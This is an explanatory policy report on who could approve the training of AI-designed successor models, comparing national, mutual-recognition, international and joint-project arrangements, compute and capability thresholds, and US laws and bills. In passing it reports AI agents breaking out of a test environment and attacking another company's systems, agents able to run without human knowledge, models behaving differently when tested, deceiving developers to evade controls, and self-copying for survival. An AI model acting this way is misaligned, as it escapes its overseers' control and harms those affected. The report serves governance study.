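# International versus national authority over approving the training of successor AI models

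## What approving successor training means and who could do it

When an AI company is about to train a new model that its current model has mostly designed, it generally does not need anyone else's consent today. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the risks of their strongest systems. The power to approve or refuse training could instead lie with a regulator in the company's own country, several regulators that accept each other's decisions, an international agency, or a joint laboratory of several states with the exclusive right to build such models.

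The approval would apply to training, which comes well before release. Governments have already intervened at the later stage. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in summer 2026. Those models already existed, and a company can use a new model to help develop the next one before any customer sees it, so a check at release may come too late to affect the successor.

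### Training, successors and self-improvement

Training sets the numbers inside a model, called weights. Developers have the model predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and use a computer to adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This usually takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scored well. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached so far, so the standard rises as models improve.

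Successor training means training a new frontier model with AI systems doing a large share of the research and engineering. Recursive self-improvement is the more extreme case, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, each of which builds the next, with little human input. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at all intellectual work. Laboratories are instead handing research to AI systems piece by piece, and the effects depend heavily on which pieces they hand over.

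OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. In AI-assisted research, people carry out all six phases and give AI systems small tasks, such as writing a function or fixing a bug. When AI systems do most of the research under human direction, agents (models that act over many steps, writing and running code by themselves) do most of the building, running and analysis, while people choose the goals and judge the outcome. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would also decide what to pursue.

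These boundaries are vague, and a law would have to specify where they lie. A rule covering any use of AI in research would apply to practically every training run at every leading laboratory, while one covering only full recursive self-improvement would, by the companies' own account, not yet apply to any.

### How much of the work AI systems already do

The most detailed account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. As of May, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it includes only production code traceable to Claude. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical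 engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system, which the model must make run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. The results are still valid for comparing models with each other and with people on this task. But someone chose the goal and scoring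 method in advance, and research of that kind is probably the easiest to hand over to AI.

There is less evidence on the harder part, choosing what to try. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

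Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best April 2026 model to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best November 2025 model. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results therefore show that models are getting better at catching mistakes, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers.

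OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Until June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked; by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, overstates this as more than three days of research output per human day. The figure measures running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and an agent can run for eight hours and achieve little. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says it does have an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated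 researcher by March 2028.

Both companies denied in 2026 that they had reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark wrote in June, "We are not there yet", and Lehane wrote on September 9 that it "is not happening today". The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, but he was using the term more loosely than Lehane, to mean AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI.

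On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its own safety policy. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold is met if an Anthropic model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of it. Anthropic based its determination on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. Outside evaluators had just put that rate at about twice what it was a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A day before the filing, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold,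 but called that assessment uncertain. The filing does not withdraw the June denial, because a laboratory can double its pace while people still choose every goal.

Anthropic has also told investors that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company can revise that intention. Such a capability may not be far off. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Clark gave odds of over 60% that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

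Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the claims. Salvaggio, who regards recursive self-improvement as speculative, notes that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. It is reasonable to suspect bias, especially in the forecasts. There is less reason to doubt the claim that agents now do much of the engineering under human direction, and that claim is enough to show that successor training is already happening.

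### Four arrangements

An approving authority is the body whose consent a developer needs to start or continue a training run. For example, a company in country A that wants to begin training a successor model would first need that body's consent.

If country A relies on a national regulator, an agency of A's government decides. The decision binds developers within A's jurisdiction, and A's law has to settle whether that means companies with headquarters in A, data centres located there, or both. A's courts and legislature can overrule the regulator, but nobody outside A can. A refusal doesn't prevent a company in country B from training a similar model.

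Mutual recognition keeps the national regulators and adds an agreement between their governments. A's regulator still decides on A's developers, but B promises to treat the approval as equal to its own, so the company could move its training run to a data centre in B without a second examination. The decision therefore binds B's government as well as the company. Only A's institutions can reverse it, but B can suspend or leave the agreement if it thinks A's regulator has grown lax. The drafters would also have to decide whether B must honour A's refusals. If it need not, a company that A has turned down can apply in B, and developers can seek out the most lenient regulator.

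With an international agency, A would no longer make the decision. Several states would found a body that can inspect developers and, in the stronger proposals, refuse a training run in any member state. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants international bodies among the enforcers of safety rules. The agency's decision would bind member governments, which would then have to enforce it on their companies. Who could overrule it depends on the founding treaty, especially its rules on vetoes. A veto lets one party block a training run or a collective decision by itself. Any holder of a veto over approvals could stop a rival's run, and any holder of a veto over refusals could keep its own run from being refused.

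In a joint project, several states run one laboratory, and only that laboratory may train models above a set level, such as a certain number of FLOP. The project's governing council decides what to train, so the same body builds the models and approves their training. The company in A can therefore never get approval to train above that level, though it may still work below it. The member governments can overrule the project's managers by whatever majority or veto they have agreed on, but no outside body checks the project unless the members create one.

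None of the four binds states that stay out. Even where a refusal is binding, the company keeps its chips, researchers and agents, and will move them to whatever the refusal does not cover. A similar shift happened at OpenAI in August 2026, after it restricted work on its model Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the drop, and the total hardly changed.

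### Why the decision matters in other countries

The basic case for giving other countries a part in the decision is that a national regulator could otherwise accept a risk on behalf of people abroad who had no say in it. A national regulator would be the obvious choice if a bad decision affected only its own country. Lehane concedes that failures of the most capable systems could reach far beyond the country that developed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes a more alarming scenario, in which models put their own survival first and copy themselves over the internet to computers around the world.

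Refusing approval also affects other countries. Anthropic argues that one laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve little, since the pause would mainly change who leads. The same reasoning applies to states. If the new leader is less careful, everyone may end up less safe, including the country that held back. In Washington, the rival people have in mind is China.

The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard model for this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both stop. Whether this description fits depends on what the parties believe. A government that thought the next training run would probably end in loss of control would have reason to stop even if its rival did not, so the disagreement over who should approve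 training is partly about how dangerous the training is.

Anthropic's stated position does not quite fit the model either. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, whereas a player in a true prisoner's dilemma would carry on even then. If Anthropic means what it says, it has an assurance problem, because it needs evidence that the others have slowed down or paused. Favaro and Clark expect this verification to be hard because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and their inputs have many ordinary uses.

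### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The question became a political issue in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted the full text with 1,224 signatures; the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. By one early count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its laboratory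 DeepMind.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Their reason was that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause now.

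Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was far too weak. He especially objected to its discussion of security measures and oversight, which he thought would be futile once self-improvement began in earnest. thezvi conceded much of this but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

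The signatories also proposed no approving authority, so a supporter of national licensing could sign next to someone who wants a single world laboratory. The companies' leaders have since been somewhat more specific. Lehane wants mandatory national rules in the United States and "compatible" international standards, which would leave the decision to each government. Amodei first proposes lasting, employee-like access to the companies for outside evaluators, then common limits among developers in democratic countries, and last, coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

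## What a developer would have to submit for approval

An approving authority needs a clear rule for when developers must ask for its consent, and "successor training" is too vague to be that rule. Existing proposals instead use one of four measures: the computing power a training run uses, the capabilities of a model, the share of research that AI systems do, or the speed at which models improve.

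### Training compute

Under a compute rule, a developer needs consent for any training run above a certain number of FLOP, and it can estimate a run's compute in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

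A draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Governments must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, and the treaty bans anything larger. The ban on further training of an existing model begins at 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop people from greatly improving older models whose weights are already public.

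The developer's report must contain all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the treaty's technical body may examine the code and data, on site or over a secure connection, with safeguards against copying. They may also request any other document about the run, and may reject the run if they don't get enough access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must also consent in writing, and either country's inspectors can demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft does not limit their grounds for withholding consent, so each country in effect has a veto. Once training begins, the technical body's staff can request checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and can order a pause if they see worrying capabilities or behaviour.

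Another version of the draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, leaves out the American and Chinese inspectors and counts a run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period any number of times, although governments may appeal against excessive delays. Default approval protects developers if the agency never responds, but the extensions let the agency delay a run that it has no good reason to refuse.

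Other proposals and laws set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed treaty thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act has special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26.

### What a frontier run would add up to

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula includes only these active parameters.

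Suppose a company wants to train a successor with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 120 times the draft treaty's ceiling, so the company would need a special exemption and could not get approval just by filing the paperwork. The filing procedure is meant for much smaller models, and an authority that wanted to use it to approve some frontier runs would have to set a far higher ceiling. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the run would occupy about 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days.

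The formula covers only the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it learns from. If our company's model wrote five trillion tokens of attempts, generating them would take about 10^25 FLOP and training on all of them another 3 × 10^25, which together would add a third to the total. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definition leaves unclear whether generating the attempts counts too. Scholefield and colleagues note a wider dispute over whether thresholds should include anything after the initial training. Leaving out reinforcement learning could be a serious omission. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

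The figure also leaves out the many small experiments developers run to test ideas before a large training run. A thousand experiments of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each would together use nine times the treaty's ceiling, yet none would reach the reporting threshold. The draft treats a large-scale search over training settings as a training run, so inspectors could object if the experiments were plainly parts of one search, but it would be harder to object if they tested a thousand loosely related ideas.

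The figure also excludes the computing used by AI agents that do research. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If that many agents each ran a model of the size in our example and wrote 50 tokens per second, they would use about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This computing doesn't change any weights, so it isn't training under the draft's definition. This is the most important gap for successor training, because the figure could be the same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP whether people or agents designed the run.

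Compute thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match our example within the treaty's ceiling after about four years and four months. A single invention can shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban much research into better training methods. A milder remedy is to lower the threshold regularly, and some researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues would revise it every couple of months.

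### Measured capability

A capability rule would depend on what a model can do in tests. OpenAI favours this approach. Lehane wants "capability-based" national regulation, with common measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. For successor training, the tests would cover AI research tasks, such as reproducing a published result or choosing the next experiment.

A model can't be tested before it exists, so a capability rule for training would have to be based on the developer's current best model. If that model could do certain research tasks unaided, the developer would need consent to train the next one. In a similar but older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggested that a developer should pause certain research whenever a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then pause related work too.

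Outsiders can test any model on the market, but to test an unreleased one they need the company's permission or a legal right of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the evaluation group METR permission to examine their most capable internal models. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge.

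It is hard to draw firm conclusions from the tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most tests of AI research ability cover software engineering and leave out much of the rest of research. Test questions can leak into training data, which inflates the scores. Results also depend on the tools and instructions a model gets, so a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model with poor tools. Models also become too capable for the tests to measure. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on all of Anthropic's hacking evaluations.

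A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Chan, Padarath and colleagues raise this problem for tests of misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues goals the developer did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations of this kind recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to use in developing its successor. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. An authority could still use a capability test to decide who must apply, as long as it did not treat a low score as approval.

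### The share of research done by AI

Of the four quantities, the share of research done by AI comes closest to measuring what makes successor training different from ordinary training. It would also matter for any red line against self-improvement without human approval. Anthropic measures it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, AI systems did large chunks of the work under close human direction, or worked more autonomously, in over 90% of the company's research and development. They "led" 26% of it, up from under 1% in February, completing that work with only high-level human supervision.

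A threshold at the lower of these levels would already cover almost everything Anthropic does. If the recent pace continues, Anthropic might soon cross even a threshold of 50% "led" by AI.

OpenAI instead counts the running time of its agents, which by November had reached 5.7 workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company uses its own metrics and reports only when it chooses. An authority would first have to decide whether to calculate the share from hours, tasks, lines of code or decisions.

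As Anthropic acknowledges, public benchmarks are little help in measuring how far AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, which actions agents may take without approval, and how much of the research budget goes to computing. They think outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the division of computing power. Most of the other measures require the company's own records.

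An outside reviewer who has records may still reach a different conclusion from the company. METR (2026) had access to some non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low, and it found the conclusion inadequately supported.

A developer could also lower the reported share of its research done by AI, without changing much in practice, by having an employee sign off on each plan an agent proposes and describing the work as human-led. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that staff already review only about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. A better test might be whether the people in charge understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal to question staff regularly without AI assistance, on the theory that below some level of understanding they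 no longer provide real oversight. Understanding would be harder to fake than a signature, though an examiner would need to know the research well enough to mark the answers.

### The rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, and other developers' safety policies contain corresponding thresholds. OpenAI's highest threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's policy describes its threshold only as progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates.

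Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn these into a common rule. They take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, subtract the score of an earlier model from the same company, and divide by the time between the two:

rate = (new score − old score) / (new date − old date)

A company crosses the threshold if its models' scores rise at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, in April 2026. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is below the threshold because it is only 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4.

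Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, but the result depends on where the trend is taken to break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the Mythos Preview jump, shows that Anthropic's estimates give an acceleration of 1.86 times if the break is at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it is at Opus 4.6. A developer could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, which is why Anterola and colleagues think auditors may need to see unreleased models.

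The cause of an acceleration is even harder to establish. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as researchers working about 40 times as fast, but Redwood guesses that a fivefold increase would be enough. An authority could avoid this dispute by acting on fast progress whatever its cause, since society would have less time to prepare either way.

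But the rule would still take effect late, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model existed, and the company can use the model to speed up research while the authority is still calculating. The rate is more useful as a condition of approval. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would pace development directly, though someone would still have to measure capabilities before release.

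### When consent could be required

Requiring consent before training gives the authority the most control, because there is no new model yet for anyone to use or steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that a duty to notify the government could grow into pre-approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The developer would submit evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, its security measures and its plans for testing. Much of this evidence would be forecasts, so the authority might refuse a harmless run or approve a dangerous one.

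Checks during training can correct some of these mistakes. A frontier run can take three months or more, which leaves time to test several checkpoints and stop if the model turns out more capable than the developer predicted. But a review that takes weeks may be useless if the model gains most of its abilities in a short final stage of reinforcement learning.

The next opportunity comes before the company uses the finished model for its own research. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment" of Astra, but ran it itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest governments could require that independent evaluators do it. The authority could then examine the system that is about to work on the next successor, rather than a forecast of it. But developers have to run a model to test it, and a company could let hundreds of researchers "test" it on their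 daily work. The rule would therefore need to limit how many people can use the model during testing and what tasks they can give it.

The best-known company proposals concern the final stage, release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's plan is weaker because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, its evaluator cannot block deployment.

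As a release rule, neither plan would control the training of successor models. Suppose a company finishes model A in January, and in March the regulator refuses to let it sell A. Since January, the company has had thousands of copies of A writing code and running experiments for model B. It starts training B in April and applies to release it in September. The regulator has ruled on A's release and will rule on B's, but it never had a say in whether A could help build B or whether B's training could begin. The refusal costs the company revenue, which may slow it down, but the company can use the chips that would have served A's customers for research instead.

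### How the rule affects the choice of authority

An international agency could apply a compute rule more easily than any of the others. A FLOP is the same in every country, and large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Foreign inspectors could count chips and check how long they ran without judging the quality of the research, although detecting undeclared runs is a separate problem.

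Inspectors checking the share of research done by AI would have to read internal logs, interview staff and decide who made the important choices. A national regulator with legal powers, or embedded evaluators inside the company, could attempt this. A government would be much less willing to let a rival's inspectors do it, because the same records show how to build a better model. Relying on inspectors' judgement also allows favouritism. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except the one it prefers.

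Capability tests lie in between. Two regulators could agree on the same tests and accept each other's results, but each would have to trust that the other had tested the strongest version of the model with good tools. Regulators can easily compare rates of progress once scores are public, but by then it is too late to decide on a training run.

A compute threshold is the easiest rule to enforce across borders, but the least informative about whether AI systems are building their own successors. Regulators could use compute to decide which runs need approval, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest with their threshold for closer oversight, and then examine capabilities and the use of AI in research before deciding whether to approve them. An international agency could apply the threshold with little access to company secrets. Examining capabilities and research would require either far more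 access than states now give each other or a national regulator whose findings other countries are prepared to believe.

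## Approval by national regulators

A government can order a company on its territory to open its records and punish it for refusing, so a national regulator is the easiest body to put in charge of approving successor training. In December 2026, however, the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom all let developers start a training run without anyone's approval.

### From filing to penalty

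Suppose a company uses model A to do most of its research and wants to train a successor, B. Under a licensing law, the company would file an application giving the planned compute, A's test results, the decisions A's copies make on their own, the security measures, and a plan for testing B during training. The law would need to set a deadline for the regulator's answer and say what happens if the regulator misses it.

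The regulator's staff, or private testers it authorises, would then examine A, because B doesn't exist yet. This step may be the hardest to put into practice. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal framework rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. Congress can require a test before a sound one exists, but the regulator would then have to approve applications on weak evidence or refuse them all.

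A national regulator could approve the training of a successor model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a compute cap, a pause at set checkpoints, or a ban on using the successor for research until testers have examined it. Conditions let a regulator act without predicting exactly what the successor will be able to do.

A company refused approval could appeal to a technical panel and then to a court, where judges would have to read trade secrets in private. A frontier training run takes about three months and many lawsuits take longer, so a company allowed to keep training during the appeal could finish the successor model before the ruling. Requiring it to stop would prevent this, but a company that was wrongly refused could then lose its lead.

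Penalties have to exceed what a company gains by ignoring the regulator. A million-dollar fine would do little to deter a company valued at hundreds of billions, so the regulator would also need the power to stop a training run or have the model's weights deleted.

Parts of this procedure already exist, mostly for release:

| Step | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
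| Filing | Safety frameworks and risk reports under state law | Notice to the Commission above 10^25 FLOP | Filing before public release | None |
| Testing | Voluntary federal tests | By the developer; the Commission may also test | By the developer and the regulator | Voluntary government tests |
| Decision | No standing procedure | No prior consent; later restriction or withdrawal | Acceptance of the filing | None |
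| Conditions | None | Measures to reduce risk | Changes before release | None |
| Appeal | Courts, with little review of export orders | EU courts | Administrative review and courts | None needed |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines or suspension of the service | None |

### American commitments and state laws

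President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the president to publish it.

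On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

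The companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These controls can cover training and internal use, but the Accord does not let the government decide on either.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. SB 53 does not require developers to get permission to train, use or release a model.

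New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has much the same reach. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. In both states, critical safety incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A federal draft left these cases out, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such an incident could happen during research, long before release.

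### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the administration ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which under export law lets officials restrict a particular company's exports without first issuing a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mills attributes the order to researchers' discovery that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

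Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported that the government did not publish the order, and that Anthropic said only that the order cited national security authorities. The Commerce Department then allowed access for selected trusted partners. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

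The order showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within a day. But it was poorly suited to controlling successor training because it restricted access by nationality. It could keep a foreign researcher at Anthropic from using Mythos 5, but an export restriction does not by itself stop an American colleague from using the same model to design the next one.

It also lacked most of the safeguards of a licensing procedure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so companies have few grounds to challenge them. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

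### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, Congress had three proposals for a national approval process. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how early the regulator could intervene.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act is the only full licensing scheme of the three, but it covers only release, not training or internal use.

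Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, applied to any developer that had started training a model above 10^26 operations, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk included risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. Developers would therefore have had to manage risks from training and internal use, but would not have needed approval to train.

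The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could also require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so these limits would apply to training. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated research. But a company that stayed within its limits would not have to apply for approval of each training run.

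Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the main rules would begin around the end of 2028. Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks a model will probably have trained its successor by then. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, a more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems develop later models. This would give CAISI information but no power to refuse approval.

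### Amodei's waiting period

In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. Anthropic proposed compulsory outside testing for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three) and government power to block deployment. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, setting out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The outline includes government power to block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

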